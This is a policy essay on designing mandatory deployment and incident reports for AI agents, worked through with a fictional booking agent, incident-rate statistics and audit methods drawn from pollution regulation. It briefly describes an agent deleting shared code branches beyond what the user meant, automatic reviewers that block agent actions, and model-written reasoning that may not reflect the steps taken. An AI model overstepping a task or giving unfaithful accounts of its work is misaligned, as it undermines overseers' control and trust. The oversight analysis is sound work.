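A high approval rate can mean that the agent makes sensible requests or that people click "approve" without reading them. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber security newsletter that discusses Anthropic's research, gives an approval rate of 93%. That figure alone can't show which explanation is right.

Data on how long people take to decide would help show how carefully they review requests. Suppose two fictional travel companies each approve 98% of large payments. Employees at one take a median of 45 seconds and open the customer's original request, while those at the other take four seconds, barely enough to read the amount. A company could game this measure by disabling the approval button for the first 30 seconds. A better test would be to insert a few requests with obvious errors and count how many the staff refuse, but that takes more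 effort than most companies could reasonably put into a yearly form.

The form also needs to separate approval by people from approval by software. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses an automatic reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. After a block, the reviewer first sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent can often find a safer way to do the task without interrupting the user. Only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer are interrupted at least once. If Cursor's customers counted every block as a human intervention, they would report far more human supervision than took place.

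Anthropic has built a similar reviewer. In one example of what it should block, adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent also tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Software can catch this kind of mistake faster than a person, so automatic review deserves its own line on the form, but it shouldn't count towards human approval, however good it is.

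The two measures give different results. According to the software company Cosmic's summary of Anthropic's research, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, while 73% appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic inferred the second figure, whereas a deployer would know from its settings whether a person was involved.

Interruptions have a similar problem. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, as tasks become more complex, the agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. If the form combined both in one total, an agent that asked more questions would seem to have stricter supervisors. The form should count them separately. It should also distinguish between employees and customers, because a customer can say whether the trip is right but not whether the agent paid the correct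 supplier.

### Irreversible actions, people and incidents

The form divides the number of irreversible actions by the number of changes the agent made, rather than by all its actions, because most actions only read information and including them makes the share look smaller. Cosmic reports that 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 searches and sends ten emails, none of which it can take back. About 1% of its actions are irreversible, but all of its changes are. If the agent made twice as many searches, the irreversible share of all actions would halve, but the risk would stay the same.

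A deployer also needs a rule for deciding which actions are reversible. One workable rule is to count an action as reversible only if the deployer can restore the earlier state without anyone else's agreement and without a loss to the customer. Under this rule, placing a hold on a seat is reversible, but sending an email or buying a non-refundable ticket is not.

The number of users can differ greatly from the number of people affected. An agent that ranks job applicants may have one user, a recruiter, but affect 10,000 applicants. The form should define a user as a person or organisation that gives the agent a task, and an affected person as anyone the agent makes a change or recommendation about. Many companies will have to estimate the number of people affected. An estimate rounded to the nearest million is good enough for planning a recall, and is better than asking a company to link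 records about people it has no other reason to identify.

Incidents are the hardest field to define. AIUC counts any event in which AI causes or materially contributes to harm, such as financial loss, an unauthorised action or a material control failure. Under this definition, one faulty price update that overcharges 1,400 customers could be one incident or 1,400. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as an open problem. The form requires both the number of separate causes and the number of people harmed, because one cause with 1,400 victims calls for a faster way to stop the agent, while 1,400 separate causes would suggest that the agent isn't ready for customers.

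As with car crashes, the number of incidents a company reports also depends on how it learns of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies should therefore say how they found each incident.

Near misses, such as an unauthorised refund that a spending limit blocks, are worth recording inside the company. But requiring companies to report them would reward those that don't look for near misses.

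### The form for the fictional booking agent

The entries below cover a later year than the earlier examples. The fictional travel company has grown from 40,000 customers to 6 million. It has also moved its automatic fare checks from the agent to an ordinary script, so the agent now handles only requests from customers and other companies' agents. The company switched to a new version of its model in June, so the agent has two set-up numbers, which the table combines.

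| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filer and model | The fictional travel company; version 1 of a commercial model until June, then version 2 | Measured |
| Runs | 40 million: 17 million on version 1 and 23 million on version 2; customers started 38.9 million and other agents 1.1 million; peak of 1,500 copies | Measured |
| Actions | 600 million: 552 million only read and 48 million changed something | Measured |
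| Sector and purpose | Travel agencies; booking and payment | Chosen from lists |
| Permissions | Read: 552 million uses. Write: 36 million uses. Spend: 12 million payments. Run code: allowed, never used. Control equipment: not allowed | Measured |
| Irreversible actions | 15 million, or 31% of changes: 12 million emails and 3 million payments for non-refundable tickets | Measured |
| Autonomy level | 3; about 0.5% of changes waited for a person | Measured |
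| Approval | 240,000 requests to employees, 98% approved, median of four seconds; no requests to customers | Measured |
| Intervention | People stopped or corrected 800,000 runs; the agent paused to ask in 6 million | Measured |
| People | 6 million users; about 10 million travellers affected | Users measured, travellers estimated |
| Incidents | 24, all involving payments: 9 on version 1 and 15 on version 2; 1,860 customers harmed; customers reported 17 of the 24 | Measured, but some may be missing |
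| Largest transaction | £1,000 without approval; no limit per hour | Measured |
| Time to stop | Nine minutes in a February drill | Measured |
| Shared models and tools | One model and one payment processor, with no tested replacement for either | Measured |
| Contact with other agents | 3.2 million runs, with agents from at least 14 companies | Minimum |

The 12 million payments put the agent in the second tier, even though no payment above £1,000 can go through without an employee. Most of the figures are totals that the company's software can produce from its logs, but the drill and the estimate of travellers would take longer.

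The agent made 40 million runs in the year this form covers, the same as in the earlier year, but the number of actions that changed something rose from 2 million to 48 million. A regulator that collected only the number of runs would have missed this increase.

The permission to run code probably came switched on with the platform, and the company can remove it at no cost. The approvals are more worrying because employees took a median of four seconds to decide on payments above £1,000, so the limit may offer little protection. An inspector could ask to see some of the 4,800 requests that employees refused. If those requests contained real errors, the employees may just be quick, but if most were refused by an accidental click, the company needs a better check.

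The lack of an hourly limit matters because stopping the agent takes time. If it makes 5,000 payments in its busiest hour, it could make another 750, worth up to £750,000, in the nine minutes after someone orders it to stop. The February drill may understate this delay, because far fewer copies run then than in the summer. The nine minutes also exclude the time before anyone notices a fault, which could be much longer, since customers reported most of the 24 incidents.

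An inspector could use these entries to decide what to ask about, though none of them would prove that the company had done anything wrong. The company could fix some of the problems before the inspector arrived.

### Information to leave out

The form should not include the text of conversations. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, explains that people give chatbots personal information they don't expect anyone to share. Competitors could also use the chatbots' answers to copy a company's product. The text may not reveal the user's purpose either. In one of Nicholas's examples, a user asks for an email about an unpaid debt, and the email could be part of a scam or a polite reminder to a colleague.

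Stein and colleagues include anonymised chat logs in their list, shared with users' consent, to support research on problems such as over-reliance on AI. They acknowledge that users who consent may not be representative of those who don't. The logs could help researchers who recruit volunteers, but they should not be part of a compulsory form. Anonymising them would not fully protect users' privacy, since Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from protected data.

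Summary figures are much safer for privacy, but according to Nicholas, a company can be vague about its methods or present the results to suit itself. Fixed definitions would remove much of that freedom.

Periodic reports should also leave out the reasoning a model writes as it works. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to keep this reasoning to help investigate attacks. AIUC objects that it may not reflect the steps the model took, and prefers records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. Investigators can reasonably use both if they treat the written reasoning as unverified. A periodic report needs neither, because it contains only totals.

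Two entries that Chan and colleagues list on the agent card would also cause trouble if a regulator copied them into a periodic form: the agent's goal, including what the user specified, and any people it has interacted with. For the booking agent, that would mean sending the government the names and travel plans of 6 million customers. Passwords, access tokens and detailed descriptions of safeguards should also stay with the company, because anyone who stole the regulator's database could use them to attack every company in it.

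Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data on model downtime. This is harmless, but the data belongs on a different form, completed by the company that hosts the model. That company can report an outage once, so 1,000 deployers don't need to report the same one.

Most fields should use fixed categories instead of free text. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend this for incident reports because a narrative can reveal more than its writer intended. Each category must be broad enough to cover several companies, or it will identify the filer. Free text is still useful for explaining an estimate, as in reports on medicines. The fictional travel company needs only one sentence to explain that it multiplied its bookings by the average number of travellers per booking and removed likely repeat customers.

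## Turning the reports into rates and trends

With completed forms from several years, a regulator could divide each agent's incidents by its runs for each year and see whether the rate rises or falls. But luck, a change in the agent's work, or a change in how the company finds incidents can also alter the rate, even if the agent is as safe as before.

### Incident databases without exposure data

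Public databases of AI incidents differ widely in how many they record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which contributors build mostly from news articles, and 9,218 in a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The OECD's software groups articles about one event only if they appear within four days, so it may count a lawsuit reported months after a death as a new incident.

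In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026, after merging 115 duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. They warn that none of their counts estimates "incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy", so the registry can't show how often agents fail, whose agents are more dangerous or whether a safeguard works.

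One of its results covers the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action in question. Of those about simple assistants, 8% involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. These percentages mostly reflect who reported what, so they are not evidence that full autonomy makes harm nearly seven times as likely. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 came from people who had found or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it hurt anyone, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in real use. A single research website contributed 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm, and leaving it out raises the overall share with harm from 24% to 31%.

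Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to make agents look dangerous. Their warning against reading the counts that way is therefore more credible. The registry is still useful for finding types of failure. For example, it contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, a type missing from a published set of 1,054 security tests that they examined. A regulator could use such records to choose the incident categories on its form.

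Governments could collect better reports than journalists do. Gailmard and colleagues use the term "adverse event reporting" for a system in which a public body gathers specified facts about harmful events from companies and users. After comparing 11 existing systems, they recommend that the law require AI developers to report a narrow list of severe events, and that anyone be able to report lesser ones voluntarily. Because an event triggers the report, a company has less discretion than when it assesses its own risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favours such a system, and adds that existing regulators may already have the powers to act on the information it collects.

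In these systems, voluntary reporters leave out events and details even when the law protects them from lawsuits, and broad definitions make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Event reports also lack exposure data. Bommasani and colleagues separately suggest that companies hosting models regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users. These figures would cover open-weight models but, like counts of model calls, would measure exposure only roughly.

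### Calculating a rate and its margin of error

The completed form for the fictional booking agent shows 24 incidents in 40 million runs. Suppose the agent had 12 incidents in 10 million runs the year before, when an ordinary script was already handling the automatic fare checks. A regulator with only the incident reports would see harm double, but dividing by runs shows that the rate fell by half, from 1.2 incidents per million runs to 0.6.

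Both rates are less certain than they look, because luck has a large effect on small counts. An agent whose true rate never changes might have 9 incidents one year and 15 the next. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. A regulator can use it to calculate a 95% interval, which is a range produced by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The interval is 6.2 to 21.0 for a count of 12 and 15.4 to 35.7 for a count of 24. Dividing the ends of each interval by the number of runs gives the interval for the rate.

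| Year | Incidents | Runs | Incidents per million runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 million | 1.2 | 0.62 to 2.10 |
| Second | 24 | 40 million | 0.6 | 0.38 to 0.89 |

The intervals overlap, so a true rate of about 0.7 could have produced both counts, but overlap is a crude test. A better test is to calculate how the 36 incidents would divide between the two years if the rate had stayed the same. The first year had a fifth of the runs, so it should have had about a fifth of the incidents, or 7.2. The probability of 12 or more in that year is about 4%, or about 8% after doubling to allow for an equally surprising result in the other direction. Researchers usually want the doubled figure to be below 5%.

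The best estimate is still that the rate halved, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of 10%. That might be enough evidence to move the agent down an inspection list, but it is not enough to credit a new safeguard with the improvement.

A record with no incidents can be even less informative. If a small company's agent had no incidents in one million runs, its observed rate is zero, but the interval extends to 3.7 per million, six times the travel company's latest rate. A regulator that checks 1,000 agents whose true rates have not changed could still flag up to about 50 of them by chance, so it should question a flagged company before penalizing it.

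Combining data from agents that run on the same model makes the estimate more precise. If ten travel companies each reported the same figures as the fictional company, the totals would be 120 incidents in 100 million runs and 240 in 400 million. The rates would still be 1.2 and 0.6 per million runs, but the intervals would narrow to 0.99–1.43 and 0.53–0.68, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the fall.

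The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent. If one faulty model update causes incidents at all ten companies, the regulator should count one cause. Victims are not independent either, because one incident can harm many customers. The 24 incidents on the fictional form harmed 1,860 customers, or 46.5 per million runs. Treating each customer as a separate event would give an interval of about 44 to 49, which is far too narrow because one more fault could have added hundreds of victims.

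### When the agent's work becomes riskier

All 24 incidents on the form involved payments, and the agent made 12 million payments that year. Suppose that customers ask fewer questions and buy more the next year, so the agent makes 24 million payments in the same number of runs.

| Year | Runs | Payments | Incidents | Per million runs | Per million payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year on the form | 40 million | 12 million | 24 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
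| Following year | 40 million | 24 million | 48 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The rate per run doubles, although no payment has become riskier. A change in the mix can also hide a problem. If the agent made 8 million payments in the year with 12 incidents, its rate was 1.5 incidents per million payments that year, compared with 2.0 on the latest form. The rate per run would have halved while the rate per payment rose by a third, though chance could easily explain a rise of that size.

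A regulator should therefore calculate a separate rate for each type of action, such as payments, cancellations and changes to customers' records. This works only if companies state which action each incident involved, as the fictional company did. To compare whole sectors, the regulator can apply each year's rates to one fixed mix of actions. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their full registry, giving every autonomy level the same mix of disclosure types. The share of records with actual harm then ranged from 34% to 45% and didn't rise steadily with autonomy, although some of the groups used to calculate those figures contain only one or two records.

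### When the company gets better at finding incidents

Suppose the fictional agent really causes 40 incidents a year. In one year the company finds 60% of them and reports 24. It then installs software that compares every payment with the booking. The next year it finds 90% of the incidents and reports 36. With 40 million runs a year, the reported rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 per million. Customers are probably better off, because the company can refund them sooner.

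The company can find out what caused the rise by running the new software on the previous year's logs. If the software finds about 36 incidents there too, better detection explains the rise. If the old logs no longer exist, the regulator can look at incidents too serious to miss, such as losses above £10,000, since better software should add few of those to the count.

The form's record of how the company found each incident is of limited use for measuring trends. Customers reported 17 of the 24 incidents, and that number could fall simply because the software starts catching faults a day before customers would have complained.

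### When reports arrive late

A customer who books in December for the following July may not discover until July that the agent paid for the wrong hotel. By then the company has filed its report. Suppose it knows of only three-quarters of the year's incidents when it files. The 24 incidents it reports will eventually become 32, which raises the rate from 0.6 per million to 0.8. The 12 incidents from the year before have had an extra year to come to light, so comparing the two rates without a correction makes the latest year look better than it was. With the correction, the rate has fallen by a third instead of half, and a fall of a third could easily be due to chance.

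Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to automated vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, where reports came an average of 170 days after the event. The curve they fitted to the delays implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, so a minority of very late ones accounts for most of the average.

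Companies could make the correction smaller by updating last year's figure in each new report. The regulator could then compare every year's count as it stood the same number of months after the year ended. It should also date incidents by when they happened rather than when they were reported. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, and in the vehicle data the variance of the monthly counts was only 1.2 times the mean when Abraham and colleagues used incident dates. With report dates, it was at least 12 times the mean, probably because news coverage comes in bursts. A Poisson interval based on report dates would therefore have been much too narrow.

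### A model from public health

Health officials often have to act on incomplete counts of cases, and Abraham and colleagues adapted their methods to AI incidents. Their model has five steps:

1. Count the incidents of one type in each month, using the AI Incident Database.
2. Raise the counts for recent months to allow for reports that have not arrived yet.
3. Divide by a measure of exposure. For automated vehicles this is miles driven in California. Nobody counts the use of deepfake software, so for deepfakes they took the stars that programmers had given eight projects on a code-sharing site and halved the weight of each star every two years.
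4. Remove the effect of media attention, measured by Google searches, because publicity can produce more reports without more incidents. They left this step out for vehicles, where they judged the spikes in attention to be brief.
5. Assign each month to a phase, according to how high the adjusted figure is and whether it is rising.

The six phases are no known incidents, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm persists at a steady level. Each phase suggests a different response, from simple monitoring to audits.

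The model did badly when tested on automated vehicles, whose collisions companies must report to California. Over 85 months, the phase it derived from news reports matched the phase derived from the mandatory reports 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). After Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, the news-based measure rose with the press coverage, while the company's reported collisions fell almost to zero.

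The mileage data helped less than Abraham and colleagues suggest. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more danger. But a trend at least as strong as this fall would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had never changed. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

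They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the model as one source of evidence. To show how, they read the incident reports and identified three points at which risk changed: the arrival of Waymo's cars in California, the arrival of Cruise's, and Cruise's departure. This is a sensible way to use weak data, but they already knew the history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel would have recognised those points at the time.

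### A framework that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues have a more modest aim. Their framework compares just two periods, estimates harm and exposure separately, and lets the analyst abstain.

The analyst begins with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. For the fictional agent, the question could be how many of the customers whose cards it charges pay a wrong amount each year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods, using direct measurements if they exist, a combination of partial sources if they don't, and expert judgment as a last resort. If the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst stops and reports that the evidence can't support an estimate.

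Otherwise the two trends determine the category.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Finally, a computer draws many possible values from the range around each estimate and records how often each category comes up. A draw in which either trend is nearly flat counts as "unclassifiable".

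In the example on automated vehicles, reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated miles rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and the simulated probability of "mitigating" is 91%. The crash counts come from federal reports, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's published totals, using the average of two figures for the company's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using just one of those figures would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. The rate falls in both cases, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether one software update made the cars safer. The federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, and the calculation doesn't account for crashes that companies no longer had to report.

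The evidence is weaker in their main case, chatbots' replies to people who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations in the United States rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations therefore grew by two-thirds, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%, so the category is again "mitigating", with a probability of 59%. Both estimates start from the same user numbers, so the fall in the share depends on OpenAI's published figures for its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots.

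They declined to classify AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. One yearly survey shows data breaches at such companies dropping from 117 to 50, which they attribute to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data. No source records which attacks used AI. Declining to classify is more useful to a regulator than guessing, because it identifies the data to ask for.

### Replacing the proxies

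Deployment and incident reports would replace most of the proxies in both methods with direct measurements of agents. The fictional agent's exposure quadrupled while its harm per run halved, so Mengesha and colleagues' framework would class it as "mitigating". If chance were the only source of uncertainty, the simulation would give that category a probability of about 96%. This is no stronger than the earlier evidence, where the probability of so many incidents in the first year was about 4%. Mandatory data would remove the guesswork about exposure, but estimates based on few incidents would still be uncertain.

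The form would need to collect monthly counts for use in Abraham and colleagues' model, which detects shifts from month to month, because a yearly total provides only one data point. The company could still file once a year and use its logs to break down its runs, actions and incidents by month. Incident reports should also include the agent's set-up number so that the regulator can divide each incident count by the same agent's number of runs.

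| Input | Proxy in the two methods | What mandatory reports would supply | What the regulator would still have to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, stars for software projects, web traffic and user numbers | Runs, and actions of each type | Use by private individuals and criminals |
| Harm | News reports and developers' published figures | Incidents by cause, and people harmed | Incidents that nobody noticed or that companies concealed |
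| Delay | The gap between an event and its news coverage | The date of the incident and the date the company learned of it | Recent incidents that have not come to light |
| Media attention | Google searches | Reports that companies must file with or without publicity | Extra complaints from customers who have read about a fault |

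## Checking that the reports are true

Every incident rate depends on figures that companies supply about themselves. A figure can be wrong because someone made a mistake, because the company chose a convenient definition or because it hid something. Each needs a different check, and a regulator that treats them all as fraud will waste inspectors' time on simple mistakes.

### Mistakes, convenient definitions and concealment

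Honest mistakes can be very large, and checking a company's calculations is a much better way to catch them than asking whether its figures are right. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported to the EPA that it emitted 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, found that the plant had begun to count all the chromium material it bought as emissions, although most of it had stayed on the aircraft or in the pollution filters. EPA staff had already asked the plant about its figures, and the plant had replied that they were accurate. Oregon's own regulator had a far lower figure because it requires companies to submit the calculations behind their estimates and checks them.

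ProPublica also tried to contact the 200 sites that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors. The list favoured sites with high figures, so it probably included more overestimates than a random list would. The reporting form caused some of the confusion, because it doesn't separate the type of chromium that causes cancer from the type that doesn't.

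A company can also count correctly under a definition that suits it. Suppose the fictional travel company decides that a double payment is not an incident if it refunds the customer within a week. An auditor who repeats the company's calculation will get the same number, so the regulator has to compare the company's written definitions with those in the law. The regulator could also send every company the same 20 invented cases and ask how many runs and incidents they contain. The answers would show which companies interpret the rules in their own favor before they file any reports.

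Concealment means leaving out or altering something that the company knows it should report, as Cruise did when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The regulator can't detect this by repeating the company's calculations, because the company controls the records, so it needs evidence from somebody else.

| Fault | Example from the fictional travel company | Check most likely to find it |
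|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An employee enters 12 million payments as 1.2 million | Comparison with last year's form and with other figures on this one |
| Convenient definition | The company ignores overcharges that it refunds within a week | Common test cases, or a second count under the law's definition |
| Concealment | A manager deletes the records of an agent that paid a fraudster | Outside records, unannounced audits and employees who speak up |

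### Comparing independent totals

The EPA checks toxic-release reports against data that the same sites file under other laws. It queries factories that declare a chemical in their water discharge reports but not in the Toxics Release Inventory. It also queries factories that report identical quantities several years in a row. According to EPA's *TRI Connections*, staff identified almost 2,000 possible errors in the 2023 data, about 40% of them by comparing data across programmes. Companies responded with about 1,000 corrected or late reports and withdrew about 50.

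For agents, a regulator could compare the deployer's count with the developer's bills, the cloud company's records of computer use and the records of companies whose tools the agent calls. Suppose the fictional travel company reports 40 million runs, as on its completed form, but the developer billed it for the equivalent of 46 million. The developer charges for model calls rather than runs, so someone has to convert one into the other. The company's logs show 600 million actions, or 15 per run, and each run needs one more call to finish. That makes 16 calls per run, and the developer billed for 736 million calls:

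736,000,000 ÷ 16 = 46,000,000 runs

(46,000,000 − 40,000,000) ÷ 46,000,000 = 13%

The regulator should look for innocent causes before suspecting the company of hiding anything. A billing month may end in a different time zone, or software that reviews the agent's actions may make its own model calls. In this example, the company's engineers go through the account and find the following.

| Explanation | Model calls | Equivalent runs |
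|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new model version on dummy bookings before the June switch | 32 million | 2 million |
| Calls that timed out and that the software sent again | 24 million | 1.5 million |
| A help-page chatbot that uses the same account | 24 million | 1.5 million |
| Still unexplained | 16 million | 1 million |

The remaining 16 million calls are about 2% of the bill. They might come from an agent that the company forgot to report. An inspector should wait until the company has ruled that out before asking whether someone left runs out deliberately.

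Leaving out runs raises a company's reported incident rate, so a company would do it mainly to stay below a reporting threshold or to hide an agent. Adding runs lowers the rate. A company with 24 incidents could reduce its rate from 0.60 per million runs to 0.52 by claiming 46 million runs instead of 40 million. A regulator should therefore also question a report that contains more runs than the developer billed for, although the company may have bought some calls from a second developer.

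Payment records allow a closer comparison, because each of the 12 million payments on the form should appear once in the payment processor's records. The processor's count of disputed charges can also show whether 24 incidents is plausible. But customers dispute charges for many reasons, so a high count would justify questions rather than a penalty.

These comparisons work only if the second record comes from a different company. When a developer runs its own agents internally, no other company bills it for their use. An auditor could compare the developer's report with its internal accounts of computing time, which engineers need for planning and would find hard to falsify consistently. But these accounts are weaker evidence than a bill from another company.

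### Auditing a sample of runs

Two totals can agree even if the entries behind them are wrong. To test the entries, an auditor can draw runs at random and compare each one with the booking, the payment and the approval record. If a share *p* of the runs contains an error, the chance that a sample of *n* runs includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of runs are wrong, each randomly drawn run has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that 299 drawn runs are all correct is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample of that size is enough whether the company made 40,000 runs or 40 million.

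| Share of runs with an error | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds no errors in 299 runs, the error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of the fictional company's runs is still 400,000 runs. A single error in the 299 would not show that the rate is high, because the 95% interval would range from less than 0.01% to almost 2%.

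Random samples of this size are a poor way to find incidents. The 24 incidents on the form harmed 1,860 customers, so about 1,860 of the 40 million runs went badly wrong. A sample of 299 would have a 1.4% chance of including one of those runs. An auditor who suspects that the company left out incidents should sample from records where incidents would show up, such as refunds and complaints. Suppose the company made 30,000 refunds that it did not link to any incident. If the agent's mistakes caused 1% of them, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one refund caused by a mistake.

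The company should hand over the complete list of runs before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise, it could correct the chosen runs before handing them over. The timing of audits should also be unpredictable. Some US air monitors operate only every third, sixth or twelfth day, and the EPA published their schedule on its website. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that at some sites with monitors on a three-day schedule, fine-particle pollution was on average about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. At 18% of these sites, accounting for the difference would have moved the area from meeting the air quality standard to failing it.

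The evaluation warned that factories could time their emissions to suit the schedule, though it did not show that any particular factory or local agency had cheated. It recommended that the EPA restrict access to the schedule and regularly compare the monitors' readings with other measurements. An AI company that knew auditors always checked the logs from November could require strict approvals that month and relax them in December. Auditors should instead choose dates at random from the whole year's logs.

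Runs that the company never logged can't appear in a sample drawn from its logs, so the auditor also needs to draw calls from the developer's bill and look for each one in the company's records. If 13% of the billed calls had no matching run, a sample of 22 calls would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

This requires the developer to keep some record of each call. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers offered business customers contracts under which they did not log the content of calls, or soon deleted it. The auditor doesn't need that content, only the time, account and size of each call and, ideally, the agent's set-up number.

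### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to overlook its mistakes. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

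The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for the new arrangement, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit usually cost.
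- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system without telling their auditors. About 29% of those auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The gap was especially wide for particles in smoke, where auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit and the re-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show that a plant complied but not so low as to look suspicious.

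The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that did not choose or pay them. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the honesty of individual auditors. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

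The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, outside the random comparison, that paying for accuracy had its own effect. The regulator was also willing to act on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected water or electricity at about 10% of the plants that filed audits. Better audits might have changed less if the plants had expected no consequences.

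The new arrangement made auditors more honest, but it made no clear difference to how many plants filed an audit. In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed none. An AI regulator would need to look for companies that have not filed, in addition to auditing those that have.

A law on deployment reports could copy all of the Gujarat reforms. The regulator would assign auditors, pay them from a fund that companies contribute to, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the work. Repeating an audit should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a second auditor can examine the same 299 runs and should reach the same result, whereas a factory's emissions may change in ten days.

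### Testing reported emissions against measurements

Part of the early reported fall in US toxic releases may not have happened. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as those the companies reported.

Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digit of each figure. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Based on the monitors' readings, they expected the reported emissions to follow a similar pattern, but the figures for lead and nitric acid did not. They concluded that plants were probably reporting inaccurate estimates for those two chemicals.

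A regulator could run the same test on thousands of deployment reports with little effort. It wouldn't work on a single form with 20 numbers. Honest rounding can also distort the expected pattern, and a company could halve every figure and still pass, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged.

Measurements at the edge of a site provide a more direct test. The EPA required 20 coke works, chemical plants and steel mills to install temporary monitors around their perimeters, and used a computer model to predict the levels the monitors would record if the companies' emissions estimates were right. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* compared the measurements with the predictions and found that the measured level was higher in 36 of 37 cases. At a coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, the measured level of benzene,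 which causes cancer, was 37 times higher than predicted.

The EPA told ProPublica that it had not determined the cause of the gap. A former EPA inspector doubted that companies were underestimating on purpose, because gas can leak from thousands of valves and nobody can estimate those leaks well without measuring them. The model that predicts how pollution spreads may also be wrong. *Ambient Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in the United States* (Padilla, Peters and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a broader comparison.

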